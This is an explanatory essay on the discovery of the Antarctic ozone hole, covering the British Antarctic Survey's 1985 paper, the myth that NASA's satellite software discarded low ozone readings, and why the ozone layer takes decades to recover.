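Farman did not find this convincing, because an October average depends on the weather. Let L be ozone before the vortex breaks up, H ozone afterwards, and f the fraction of October that comes before the break-up. The monthly mean is then roughly

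$$M = fL + (1-f)H$$

Suppose, using invented round figures, that ozone measures 280 DU inside the vortex and 400 DU after the vortex breaks up. If the break-up comes in the middle of October, the October mean is 340 DU. If it comes in November, the October mean is 280 DU, which is 60 DU lower even though the ozone inside the vortex hasn't changed. A run of late break-ups could therefore look like a loss of ozone.

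Shanklin later said that a different graph had convinced the team. It plotted the lowest 11-day average of ozone for each spring, and it showed a systematic decline. Averaging over 11 days smooths out single bad readings, and the lowest average normally falls before the break-up, so it follows L and depends little on f.

Farman remembered that a related comparison had persuaded him. In the first two decades of the record, Antarctic ozone was at about the same level after the polar night as before it. By the early 1980s, it was far lower afterwards. The yearly minimum, which had normally come in autumn, around March, had moved to spring.

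According to Norton's reconstruction, Farman called Gardiner into the office on Sunday 11 November. They picked out the October readings taken directly from the Sun, the most reliable kind, and reworked enough of them to satisfy themselves. Farman was due to meet an advisory committee that week and did not want to raise the matter unless he was sure. He told the committee that Antarctic ozone had unmistakably changed and that CFCs were probably to blame. The members advised him to publish quickly.

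### The paper of May 1985

Farman recalled submitting the paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve 1984. It appeared less than five months later, on 16 May 1985.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone had fallen considerably while the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, the British research funding body. The change at Argentine Islands was smaller.

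The paper also rightly criticised applying results from one-dimensional models built for 30°N to the whole world. It was right, too, to include February data as a contrast with October, which helped to show that the instrument was sound.

The paper's best-known graph plotted October ozone with the amounts of two CFCs in the air. The team turned the CFC axis upside down and adjusted its scale so that the rising CFCs followed the falling ozone. Shanklin later said he was slightly surprised that the journal allowed this, and he conceded to Norton that they perhaps should not have done it. Inverting an axis and choosing its offset and scale can bring any steadily rising curve close to any steadily falling one. The graph therefore made the proposed link easy to see but was very weak evidence for it.

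Farman's stronger argument was that chlorine had clearly increased, while he knew of no change in Antarctic winds or temperatures that could account for the loss. He later regretted not explaining why weather balloons should have detected any large change in circulation where the ozone was lost. A 30% fall in total ozone had to come mostly from a narrow layer of the lower stratosphere, because there is not enough ozone above or below it, and the balloons reached that layer. Other scientists did not accept that the argument settled the question, and rising air was ruled out only by the aircraft measurements of 1987.

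For the chemistry, the team proposed that extreme cold, lasting from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox, made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. Chlorine would act mainly by changing the ratio of nitrogen dioxide to nitric oxide. One reaction that raises this ratio is

$$\mathrm{ClO + NO \rightarrow Cl + NO_2}$$

Together with the way ultraviolet light varies with height near the pole, the paper argued, this could explain the losses.

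Chlorine, cold and returning sunlight all proved essential to the loss. But the proposed mechanism was wrong because it relied on reactions between gases and left out the surfaces of cloud particles, where the chlorine is freed. Farman admitted to Norton that it might have accounted for a loss of 10 or 15% but not 30%. He insisted on offering an explanation anyway because he thought observations alone would make less of an impression. Shanklin saw his task as establishing the facts and left the explanation to others.

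The chemical company ICI saw the paper before publication and objected that the link to CFCs was not good science. Farman agreed, but kept the passage about it because he could see no other change in the Antarctic atmosphere that would explain the data. One of the journal's referees called the result impossible, but added that if true it was interesting and should be published. Another referee was Susan Solomon, who proposed the cloud chemistry a year later.

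### Syowa, the South Pole and the advantages of Halley

Solomon's review drew Farman's attention to Japanese results from Syowa station. Shigeru Chubachi had observed unusually low spring ozone there in 1982 and reported it in 1984, before the British paper, but his report went largely unnoticed.

In the interviews with Norton, Farman and Shanklin both attributed this to Syowa's record. Japanese observers had measured ozone there since 1966, but with gaps, so Chubachi had a few striking values and no long, unbroken series to compare them with. A reader could not tell whether 1982 was part of a decline or just an odd year. According to Farman, Chubachi also favoured an explanation based on air movements, which would have given readers no reason to expect the low values to return.

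These judgements may be biased, since they come from the team that received most of the credit, and Chubachi did publish first. But the argument about context is sound, and Shanklin had the same problem when he looked up the published data from other Antarctic stations. Most showed plausible declines, but none were as conclusive as Halley's.

Halley's location also helped, because the centre of the ozone hole often lies towards the Atlantic side of the continent, where Halley is. Syowa was inside the vortex in some years and outside it in others. At Faraday, near the edge of the vortex, ozone could change by half from one day to the next, so the decline there was harder to separate from the weather.

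The South Pole is deeper inside the vortex than Halley, but it gets sunlight too late for measuring the deepest losses. Halley's main observing season starts on 6 September, when the noon Sun there is about 8° above the horizon (Shanklin, 2017, *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985*). The Sun does not get that high at the South Pole until about 14 October, when the deepest losses are usually over. Some of the South Pole readings from those years were also faulty.

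### How much sooner?

A common test for an unusual year is whether it falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline average. If Halley's October values from 1957 to 1973 are x₁ to x₁₇, then

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17}x_i,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{17}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},\qquad \text{threshold}=\bar{x}-2s$$

If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary Octobers fall below the threshold, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 21%. If each year is independent of the last, three particular Octobers in a row would all fall below it by chance only about once in 85,000 cases, so three low years in a row are much better evidence than one.

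Replacing the individual October means with a straight line gives approximate dates for when Halley's decline would have passed this test. These dates are not a published result. Solomon and colleagues described a smooth decline from about 1975 and put the average for 1980–1984 at 30% below the baseline. The middle of that period is 1982, seven years after 1975, so the line falls by about 4.3% of the baseline a year. It reaches a loss of 39% in 1984, somewhat more than the one-third that UKRI gives, so it probably overstates the loss a little towards the end.

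The answer depends on the normal scatter, s. The table also allows a year and a half after the third low October for the ship to bring the sheets home and staff to work through them, because Farman said the team was always about a year behind.

| Scatter, as a share of the mean | Loss needed to pass the threshold | First October below it | Third in a row | Result ready | Lag to May 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
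| 5% | 10% | 1978 | 1980 | Spring 1982 | About 3 years |
| 7.5% | 15% | 1979 | 1981 | Spring 1983 | About 2 years |
| 10% | 20% | 1980 | 1982 | Spring 1984 | About 1 year |
| 12.5% | 25% | 1981 | 1983 | Spring 1985 | None |

The lag would be three and a half to six and a half years if counted from the first low October instead, with no allowance for shipping or processing. Much of that time was needed to collect repeated observations and get them back to Cambridge. By this estimate, a team that kept up with its data could have published up to about three years earlier, but not ten years earlier.

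Even this test depends on knowledge that nobody had at the time. It uses October, which Farman had good reason to consider the worst month for finding a trend. Someone who did not know where to look would have had to check every month. Seven months at two stations make 14 tests a year, and if the tests were independent, ordinary scatter would produce at least one false alarm in more than a quarter of all years. Ending the baseline in 1973 also depends on hindsight, because that choice makes sense mainly to someone who knows that the decline came later.

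Shanklin later recalculated the ozone values from 1973 onwards, using newer figures for how strongly ozone absorbs light, and adjusted the earlier values to match. In 1981 the team had only provisional calibrations, and a 10% drift in those could have looked much like the start of a real trend.

Both men saw some advantage in the delay. Shanklin thought the long gap in processing made the contrast between earlier and recent Octobers obvious, whereas someone who processed each year's data as it arrived might never have looked back. Farman said that a year or two earlier the effect would have been small enough to confuse them, and that by 1984 nobody needed statistics to see it. He has a point about persuading sceptics, but the effect was easier to see because the harm had grown while they waited.

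Some of the delay was avoidable. More staff could have cleared the backlog sooner, and a routine plot of each month against its own past would have shown the team that October ozone was falling, even without a theory to explain why. BAS could also have shared its newer readings. It had sent its recalculated older series to the international archive but held the newer figures back because Farman saw little point in circulating numbers he expected to revise. He acknowledged to Norton that this was partly laziness. Shanklin did write to an American satellite group to ask whether it was also seeing low values, but nothing came of the letter.

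## Did NASA's software discard the satellite evidence?

NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since late 1978, yet a small British team with a ground instrument announced the Antarctic loss first. According to a popular story, NASA's programmers assumed that ozone could never fall so far, so their computers threw the low readings away, and NASA found the hole in its own archive only after the British paper appeared. Time's *The Heat Is On* reported that the computers had dismissed any drop of 30% or more as suspicious.

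The software kept the lowest readings but marked them as doubtful. The people who ran it say they noticed the marks in mid-1984, almost a year before the British paper, and then lost months because they compared the readings with a wrong figure from a ground station. Most of this account comes from NASA scientists recalling their own work, so it matters which parts other sources support.

### How the satellite measured ozone

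Nimbus-7 carried two ozone instruments. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped total column ozone over the globe. The Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV) also estimated how ozone varied with height. Both measured the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back to space. As in ground measurements, more ozone means less light at the wavelengths ozone absorbs.

The returning light also depends on how high the ozone is, so software cannot calculate the total from brightness alone. Bhartia and McPeters explain that such calculations are unstable unless they start from a realistic guess about how the ozone is distributed by height. NASA therefore used 21 standard profiles, based on balloon soundings at lower altitudes and on ground-based, rocket and satellite measurements higher up. Their ozone totals ranged from 200 to 650 DU.

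For each profile, a computer can work out how much light should come back. Suppose a measurement N falls between the values N₁ and N₂ calculated for neighbouring profiles with totals X₁ and X₂. In simplified form, the ozone amount is then

$$X = X_1 + (X_2 - X_1)\,\frac{N - N_1}{N_2 - N_1}$$

A measurement 40% of the way from the 200 DU profile to the 250 DU profile gives 220 DU. There was no profile below 200 DU, so the software had to extrapolate beyond the range in which anyone had tested it.

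*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed in full a letter in which Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, described the safeguard. The software flagged any result below 180 DU as possibly wrong. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad because of errors in encoding or transmission. Even one in a thousand would be 50,000 bad measurements a year. Random noise also had more effect when the Sun was low, as it is over Antarctica in early spring.

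Flagged readings stayed in the record, so anyone could go back to them. But flagging can still hide a change from ordinary users of the data, and Bhartia and McPeters write of a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. Suppose half of a region has flagged readings of 160 DU and the other half has unflagged readings of 220 DU. The true average is 190 DU, but someone who leaves out the flagged readings gets 220 DU and sees far less loss.

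To recover the low values, the team made new profiles by extending the trend between the two lowest existing ones. For a total of 150 DU, the amount of ozone p at each height z would be

$$p_{150}(z) = 2\,p_{200}(z) - p_{250}(z)$$

These profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, where the ozone loss was concentrated, so the first maps were somewhat inaccurate. Bhartia and McPeters found that the patterns in the first maps still closely resembled those in later maps made with correct profiles.

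### From October 1983 to August 1986

In 1975, the US Congress asked NASA to monitor the upper atmosphere, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present*. Nimbus-7 was poorly suited to the task. Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the ozone data, said in an interview with Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that its designers had planned for one year of operation and had not intended it to track small changes. Within about a year of launch, contamination had degraded both ozone instruments, and an international panel judged them unfit to track the slight decline that models predicted. The team did not find a correction for total ozone until about 1983.

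Processing also ran nearly nine months late, because computers were slow and there were no digital links to carry the data, so the software processed the October 1983 readings in mid-1984. McPeters wrote that 1983 was the first year in which ozone in the hole fell below the 180 DU threshold, and that his team noticed a sudden increase in flags during its quality checks. By his account, the filter alerted the team to the low readings.

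A sudden increase in bad data usually means a broken sensor, and the satellite was well past its planned life. The team soon ruled out a general fault. Gavin Schmidt (2017) points out in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that readings outside the polar vortex were normal. The next step was to compare the satellite's readings with those from an instrument on the ground.

According to McPeters, the only Antarctic ground readings available came from the American station at the South Pole. BAS had not sent its recent Halley figures to the international archive in Canada. The South Pole station, which NASA had long trusted for such comparisons, reported about 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180.

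The station's readings were wrong because the observers had used the pairs of wavelengths labelled A′, C′ and D′ instead of A, C and D. Ozone absorbs each pair differently, so treating readings from one pair as readings from another gives a false result. In 1986 Walter Komhyr and his colleagues withdrew the station's data for October to December 1983 as erroneous and impossible to correct.

The false reading made a real loss look much less likely. Let e be the chance that the station wrongly shows normal ozone during a real loss, and assume that it is equally likely to show a loss when ozone is normal. Then

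$$\frac{P(\text{loss}\mid 300)}{P(\text{fault}\mid 300)} = \frac{P(\text{loss})}{P(\text{fault})}\times\frac{e}{1-e}$$

where "loss" means that the ozone had really gone and "fault" means that the satellite was wrong. Suppose the team had thought the two equally likely and had put e at 2%. The reading of 300 DU would then have moved the odds to 49 to 1 against a real loss. These numbers are invented, but they show why a careful team would hesitate.

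In October 1984 NASA received new readings directly from the South Pole station, and these agreed with the satellite data. The NASA team submitted an abstract that December for a conference in Prague the following August. By Farman's account, the British group submitted its paper to *Nature* the same month, so the two groups seem to have been ready to report their findings within weeks of each other. The British paper was published three months before the conference.

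In Prague, Bhartia showed a map of the hole as it was on 1 October 1983 and two images taken on 3 October, four years apart. Between the two images, ozone had fallen sharply over Antarctica but had not noticeably changed at lower latitudes. The British had measured the loss at two stations, and the maps showed that it extended over the whole continent.

The talk was never published as a paper. Sherwood Rowland borrowed the map at another meeting later that month and passed it to the New York Times, which printed it on 7 November with Walter Sullivan's report, *Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica* (1985). Richard Stolarski and his colleagues at NASA published the first full analysis in *Nature* in August 1986. Between 1979 and 1985, the lowest October ozone values had fallen by 40%, and the higher values in the band around the hole by 20%.

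### Documents and recollections

| Event | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shanklin asks NASA about low ozone | October 1983 | Copies of his letter and the reply |
| Team notices the flags | June, July or August 1984 | Recollection |
| South Pole readings contradict the satellite | Mid-1984 | Recollection of the comparison; Komhyr's group withdrew the readings in print in 1986 |
| New South Pole readings support the satellite | October 1984 | Recollection |
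| Team submits its abstract | December 1984 | Text of the abstract; the month comes from participants |
| Bhartia shows the map | August 1985 | Conference volume; later copies of the slides |
| Full analysis appears | August 1986 | Published paper |

The accounts differ on when the team noticed the flags. McPeters gave July 1984 in his letter, but the article he later wrote with Bhartia gives June. According to Schmidt, the processing started in August. A nine-month delay from October would mean July, and memory could easily be off by a month either way. All three dates are well before the British paper.

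The abstract is the best evidence that NASA did not simply react to that paper. Its title refers to unusually low ozone over the south polar region in October of 1983 and 1984. If the team submitted the abstract in December, it must have largely cleared its backlog by then, because the October 1984 readings were only two months old. Komhyr's withdrawal is also useful support, because it confirms that the South Pole readings were false without relying on the satellite team's memories. Neither document shows when someone first looked at the flags.

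The sources also disagree about how low ozone had fallen before 1983. Schmidt says that no observation had been below 200 DU. McPeters said only that there had been no reliable measurement below 180 DU. He and Bhartia later wrote that satellites had recorded values of 200 DU over Antarctica as far back as 1970, and that nobody knew at the time whether these were errors. Those values conflict with NASA's reason for the 220 DU threshold, which was that Antarctica had no lower readings before 1979. The statements are compatible only if NASA later rejected the early low values as unreliable.

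NOAA reports that observers at Dumont d'Urville, a station at 67°S, obtained even lower values of 110 to 120 DU in 1958 using photographic plates. McPeters may have had such results in mind when he specified "reliable" measurements. Earlier strange low values gave the team more reason to suspect an error when new ones appeared.

### How the story spread

McPeters blamed the story on a colleague who had answered a question on the American science programme NOVA but had not been directly involved in processing the data. The speaker in the transcript of NOVA's *The Hole in the Sky* is Stolarski, who explained that the instrument's designers had not expected such low ozone values, so the computers "were programmed to simply drop values that low". The narrator added that NASA had programmed its computers to ignore what was most interesting. Yidio's television listing, *NOVA Season 14 Episode 16*,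 gives the air date as 24 February 1987.

McPeters's word is the main evidence that the story began there, and other people may have told it earlier. But Stolarski was a credible source, since he had led the 1986 analysis. A reader's comment under Schmidt's article describes a lecture many years later in which Stolarski showed a statement by Rowland that NASA had programmed its software to "reject, but notify". Stolarski reportedly remarked that Rowland had not got it quite right either, then moved on.

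The details changed with each retelling. *Time* put the limit at a 30% drop, which would be about 245 DU if normal spring ozone is 350 DU. That is far above the real threshold of 180 DU. In November 1987 the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that the computer code had deliberately thrown out the low values. Statisticians came to blame "robust" methods, which limit the influence of extreme values on a result, but NASA's software only checked whether a reading fell within a set range.

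Friedrich Pukelsheim, a German statistician, tried to find the source of the story. Colleagues knew the story but could not give him any facts. The newspaper's writer no longer had her material and sent him to Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist. Crutzen had also heard the story but could not confirm it. He suggested that Pukelsheim ask NASA, and McPeters's letter was the reply.

The correction had little effect. The Week's *Joseph Farman, 1930–2013* still said that NASA had admitted collecting the same data as the British but dismissing them. Elder (2014), in *It is a Mistake to Discount Pesky Cases*, repeated another statistician's version, in which scientists threw out a spike in radiation for years. Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, admitted that he had often told the standard story. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page for statistics teachers, describes the story as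 a common cautionary tale about outliers but directs readers to Pukelsheim.

*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) later drew a more careful lesson from the story. It repeated the claim that the software omitted extreme data, but argued that no code review would have found a fault because the program was working as intended. It attributed the mistake to the assumption that ozone loss would begin high in the atmosphere. However, a more direct cause of the flag was the lack of any standard profile below 200 DU.

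### The British side of the story

Farman was unconvinced by NASA's defence. In an interview for the British Library, which a reader quoted under Schmidt's article, he claimed that NASA had flagged about 70% of the data for one October, apparently in 1984, but that nobody was looking at the flags. He said someone had forgotten to make the software report how much data it was disregarding each month. He complained that NASA would spend millions of dollars on a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the results.

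His figure of 70% of a month's data can only refer to readings over Antarctica, because even a hole of 25 million square kilometres covers just 5% of the Earth. Farman was also describing NASA's work as an outsider, and he dated its first maps to October 1985, two months after Bhartia had shown one in Prague. But McPeters had an obvious interest in showing that his team had been alert, and there is no dated record of the quality check to settle the matter.

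Farman did agree with NASA on two points. He said that "at least they didn't delete it", and he thought NASA had known about the problem before May 1985, perhaps by January. The reader who posted the interview took the second remark to mean that NASA had heard about the British results. If it had, that would weaken the claim that the two groups worked independently, though an abstract from December would still be earlier than January.

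Jonathan Shanklin had contacted NASA before any of this. On 10 October 1983 he wrote to Harry Bloxom at the agency's Wallops centre in Virginia, reporting ozone of around 200 DU at Halley. He asked whether satellite data could confirm it and whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. The head of the balloon projects branch replied on 29 November that he had forwarded the letter to Alfred Holland, who worked on ozone measurements at Wallops.

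The satellite team worked at another NASA centre, Goddard in Maryland. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that Holland had contacted anyone there. They also argue that contacting Goddard would not have helped at the time, because it had not yet processed the data for that spring. That is a fair argument about late 1983, but in mid-1984 the team needed such a reading to compare with its own.

Shanklin gave two accounts of the correspondence. He told Norton in 1999 that he had written to Bloxom and received one reply. In a 2018 comment under Schmidt's article, he said that the letters published there had gone to a balloon group, and that he had separately asked a satellite group about the low values and received no answer. The letter to Wallops also asked about satellites, so he may have remembered one inquiry as two. Alternatively, he may have written a second letter that has not been found.

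He also recalled that NASA's Satellite Ozone Analysis Centre had sent BAS the times at which satellites would pass over its stations. Observers took extra readings at those times, and BAS sent them to NASA. If these included Halley readings from October 1983, someone at NASA already had the data that McPeters's team lacked. But Farman told Norton that he remembered no satellite comparisons before 1986 and thought the link with Wallops had concerned balloon instruments.

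### Where the time went

The flag cannot explain why NASA missed the decline before 1983. By McPeters's account, ozone first fell below 180 DU that year, so the threshold would not have excluded the higher values of earlier Octobers. Those values were already falling. Bhartia told Hansen that there were hints of the hole in 1981, though it became clear only in about 1983. Shanklin's point that people who process data as they arrive may never look back could also apply to NASA. The satellite team also had good reason to distrust slow changes in its readings, because it knew the instruments had deteriorated.

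The Prague conference took place 22 months after October 1983. If the team noticed the flags in July 1984, slow processing accounted for the first nine of those months. The team then waited three months for a sound reading from the South Pole, submitted the abstract two months later, and waited another eight months for the conference. Bhartia and McPeters say the team spotted the anomaly within hours of processing the data. If that is right, the filter caused almost none of the delay.

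Even without a flag, the team would have had to decide whether to believe the low values. The satellite had no valid profile for them, and the only available ground station contradicted them. In the earlier calculation, if another station with the same error rate had agreed with the satellite, the odds of a real loss would have risen by a factor of 49, bringing them back to even. Halley could have been that station, since Shanklin's letter shows that BAS knew its October 1983 values within days, long before the full records arrived by ship.

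Bhartia and McPeters conclude that satellites need good ground and balloon measurements. Schmidt puts more weight on poor communication between research groups. The evidence supports both, and the two problems made each other worse. The South Pole error mattered so much because the Halley readings had not reached the people who could have used them. NASA was also slow to share its findings. By December 1984 the team trusted its result enough to submit an abstract, but it chose a conference eight months away.

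Farman's complaint about the flags is still reasonable. NASA could easily have produced a monthly count of rejected readings for each region and shared it with other scientists. The count might have led someone with Halley's figures to contact NASA, although it would not have shown whether the instrument or the atmosphere had changed.

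## Why does the ozone layer take decades to recover after emissions fall?

World emissions of ozone-depleting substances peaked in 1987, but the atmospheric concentration of CFC-12, the most abundant CFC, kept rising until about 2003. Ozone loss depends on the amount of these gases in the air, not on annual emissions, and that amount can keep growing long after emissions start to fall.

### The one-box model

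The simplest way to calculate this is to treat the whole atmosphere as a single well-mixed box. Let C be the amount of a gas in the box, E the amount emitted each year and T the gas's atmospheric lifetime. In a short time dt, emissions add E dt. If every molecule has the same chance 1/T of breaking down in a year, then C dt/T disappears over the same time. The amount therefore changes at the rate

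$$\frac{dC}{dt} = E - \frac{C}{T}$$

The international ozone assessments, which come out every four years, use the same model to project future concentrations. According to Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels*, the assessments calculate it in yearly steps. Leaving out a factor that converts tonnes into concentrations, each step is

$$C_t = e^{-1/T}\,C_{t-1} + E_{t-1}\,T\left(1-e^{-1/T}\right)$$

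The first equation shows that C falls only when E is smaller than C/T, so a cut that leaves emissions above C/T only slows the growth. In the early 1970s, the air held about five years' worth of CFC production, so C was roughly 5E. With a lifetime of 52 years, removal was 5E/52, or about 10% of emissions. Governments would have had to cut emissions by about 90% to stop the amount of CFCs in the air from growing. If they had halved emissions, the amount would still have grown at about 45% of its previous rate.

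As an ozone-depleting gas builds up in the atmosphere, more of it breaks down each year, so a smaller percentage cut in emissions is enough to stop the growth. But the gas then levels off at a higher concentration, which takes longer to come back down.

If emissions stay constant, the solution is

$$C(t) = ET + (C_0 - ET)\,e^{-t/T}$$

where C₀ is the starting amount. The amount drifts towards ET and stays there. If emissions stop completely, only C₀e^(−t/T) remains, which is 37% of the starting amount after one lifetime and 14% after two. A lifetime of 100 years therefore doesn't mean that the gas is gone after 100 years.

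Even small emissions can keep a long-lived gas from declining. Halon-1301, a bromine compound used in fire extinguishers, has a lifetime of 72 years, so the air loses only about 1.4% of it a year. According to NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022), small continued releases raised its concentration by 19% in the two decades after 1999.

### What removes the gases

CFCs break down almost entirely in the stratosphere. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, an annex to the 2022 ozone assessment, list how long each gas would last if only one removal process existed. Sunlight in the lower atmosphere alone would take 12,500 years to reduce CFC-12 to 37%. The stratosphere alone would take 103 years. Removal rates add up, so the combined lifetime is

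$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{12{,}500} + \frac{1}{103}, \qquad T \approx 102 \text{ years}$$

Slow transport is one reason this takes a century. Burkholder and colleagues use 20 years as the shortest possible lifetime for removal in the stratosphere, because even a gas that broke down as soon as it arrived would first have to get there. CFC-12 lasts much longer because it breaks down only high in the stratosphere, and much of the air that enters the stratosphere sinks back out with most of its CFC-12 intact. CFC-11 breaks down more easily, so it lasts about half as long.

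Methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, contains hydrogen, so it reacts with hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere. Its lifetime would be 6.1 years if hydroxyl alone removed it, 38 years if it were lost only in the stratosphere, and 94 years if it were lost only to the ocean. With all three acting together, its lifetime is 5.0 years.

The table lists the lifetimes in the 2022 assessment. The last two columns follow from the one-box model with no further emissions.

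| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Main removal | Half gone after | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 102 | Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere | 71 years | 61% |
| CFC-113 | 93 | Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere | 64 years | 58% |
| CFC-11 | 52 | Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere | 36 years | 38% |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 30 | Stratosphere, with some uptake by ocean and soil | 21 years | 19% |
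| Methyl chloroform | 5.0 | Hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere | 3.5 years | Less than 0.01% |

Scientists estimate these lifetimes from satellite data, models, and comparisons of measured concentrations with known emissions. The 2006 and 2010 assessments used 45 years for CFC-11, and later ones have used 52. The estimate for carbon tetrachloride rose from 26 years to 32, then fell to 30.

### Methyl chloroform and CFC-12

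In *The NOAA Ozone Depleting Gas Index*, Montzka, Dutton and Vimont (2024) track how much each gas contributes to ozone-destroying chlorine over Antarctica, in parts per trillion (ppt). They calculate each contribution from surface air samples using a fixed weight for each gas, so it rises and falls with the gas's concentration.

Methyl chloroform's contribution fell from 400 ppt in 1992 to 3 ppt in 2024. Between 1998 and 2008, it fell from 214 to 35 ppt. With no emissions, a gas with a five-year lifetime would have fallen to 29 ppt over that decade, so emissions must have been close to zero.

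CFC-12's contribution peaked at 934 ppt in 2003 and was still 832 ppt in 2024, a fall of 11% in 21 years. Even with no emissions after the peak, it would have fallen by only 19%. The same treaty limited both gases, and their declines differ mostly because of chemistry.

Most of the early progress came from the decline of methyl chloroform. Between 1995 and 2005, the combined contribution of all the gases fell by 296 ppt. Methyl chloroform's contribution fell by 273 ppt, and the changes in the other gases nearly cancelled out. By 2014 only 12 ppt of methyl chloroform was left, so nearly all later progress has had to come from gases that disappear more slowly.

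### How long should CFC-11 and CFC-12 take?

If emissions had stopped when a gas reached its peak, the time needed to return to the 1980 level would be

$$t = T\,\ln\frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{C_{1980}}$$

Burkholder and colleagues give 2020 concentrations of 224 ppt for CFC-11 and 497 ppt for CFC-12. Scaling these by the changes in NOAA's index gives the peak and 2024 values below. The 1980 levels are round figures, but an error of 10 ppt in either would change the answer by only about three years.

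| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 267 ppt (1994) | 541 ppt (2003) |
| 1980 level, approximate | 165 ppt | 300 ppt |
| Time to return with no emissions | 52 × ln(267/165) ≈ 25 years | 102 × ln(541/300) ≈ 60 years |
| Year of return | 2019 | 2063 |
| Calculated 2024 level with no emissions | 150 ppt | 440 ppt |
| Actual 2024 level | 215 ppt | 482 ppt |

Both gases have fallen more slowly than calculated, and the gap is much larger for CFC-11. CFC-11 should have returned to its 1980 level in about 2019, but in 2024 it was still about 30% above that level.

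CFC-11 must have continued to enter the air, because a fall from 267 to 215 ppt in 30 years with no emissions would require a lifetime of about 139 years, far longer than any recent assessment has used. At an average level of about 240 ppt, the atmosphere removes 4.6 ppt a year. The level fell by an average of only 1.7 ppt a year, so emissions must have added about 2.9 ppt a year, replacing more than 60% of what was removed.

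Some of those CFC-11 emissions came from production that was still legal before 2010, and some came from illegal production in eastern Asia after 2012. Much of the rest came from products made with CFC-11 years or decades earlier.

### Banks

A bank is the amount of an ozone-depleting substance (ODS) held in existing equipment, foams, stockpiles and other products. The gas in a refrigerator, for instance, may escape only when someone scraps the refrigerator. According to IT-Online (2025), banned chemicals remain in building insulation and landfills.

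The assessments calculate emissions from a bank in two steps. If B is the size of the bank, P yearly production, r the fraction of the bank that leaks each year and d the fraction of new production that escapes in the same year, then

$$E_t = rB_t + dP_t$$

$$B_{t+1} = (1-r)B_t + (1-d)P_t$$

Ending production sets P to zero, but E remains at rB and shrinks only as the bank empties. The gas therefore has to go through two slow declines, first out of the products and then out of the air. Starting with a bank B₀, the amount in the air after production ends is

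$$C(t) = C_0e^{-t/T} + \frac{rB_0}{1/T - r}\left(e^{-rt}-e^{-t/T}\right)$$

To take hypothetical figures, suppose that when CFC-11 in the air peaked, products held a quarter as much of it as the air did and leaked 3% of their contents a year. Even with no new production, CFC-11 in the air would take about 35 years to return to its 1980 level, instead of 25 without the leaks.

Nobody can measure a bank directly. One method subtracts all past emissions from all past production, but the result is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If production totalled 100 units and emissions 85, each known to within 5%, the bank would be 15 units with an error of roughly 7. The other method counts refrigerators, foams and other products and estimates how much each contains. The two methods have given very different results.

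The 2022 assessment combined the evidence statistically. For each gas, its modellers started with plausible ranges for production and leak rates, ran the equations from the first year of production, and gave more weight to the combinations that matched measured concentrations. They also allowed for countries having produced more than they reported. The resulting estimates of the banks were larger than those used in earlier assessments. Lickley and colleagues think this approach is supported by evidence of unreported production, including Soviet production in the 1980s that amounted to about 20% of the world's CFC-11.

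### From the surface to the polar stratosphere

Surface measurements show how much chlorine is on its way to the ozone layer years before it arrives. Air enters the stratosphere mainly in the tropics, rises, moves towards the poles and sinks there. According to Montzka and colleagues, it takes an average of about 3 years for air from the lower atmosphere to reach the mid-latitude stratosphere, and about 5.5 years to reach the Antarctic stratosphere.

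The longer route also exposes the gases to stronger ultraviolet light, which frees more of their chlorine before they arrive. A CFC-12 molecule has two chlorine atoms, so 497 ppt of CFC-12 carries 994 ppt of chlorine. In NOAA's index for 2020, 858 ppt of this chlorine (about 86%) is free in Antarctic air, compared with only 230 ppt (about 23%) in mid-latitude air.

Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) combines the delay, the release of chlorine and the greater power of bromine in one number. Lickley and colleagues give its general form as

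$$\mathrm{EESC}(t) = a\left(\sum_{\mathrm{Cl}} n_i f_i \rho_i + \alpha\sum_{\mathrm{Br}} n_i f_i \rho_i\right)$$

The first sum covers chlorine atoms and the second covers bromine atoms. For each gas i:

- nᵢ is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule.
- ρᵢ is the concentration that the gas would have in that part of the stratosphere if none of it had broken down.
- fᵢ is the fraction that has broken down, relative to CFC-11, and a is the fraction for CFC-11 itself.
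- α is how much more ozone a bromine atom destroys than a chlorine atom, about 60 times as much at mid-latitudes and 65 over the poles.

Because α is so large, bromine compounds account for about a quarter of the Antarctic total, although the air contains only a few parts per trillion of each.

The transport delay enters through ρᵢ:

$$\rho_i(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t}\rho_{i,\text{entry}}(t')\,G(t-t')\,dt'$$

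Here ρ with the label "entry" is the concentration in air as it enters the stratosphere, and G is the share of the air with each travel time. The integral is a weighted average of past concentrations.

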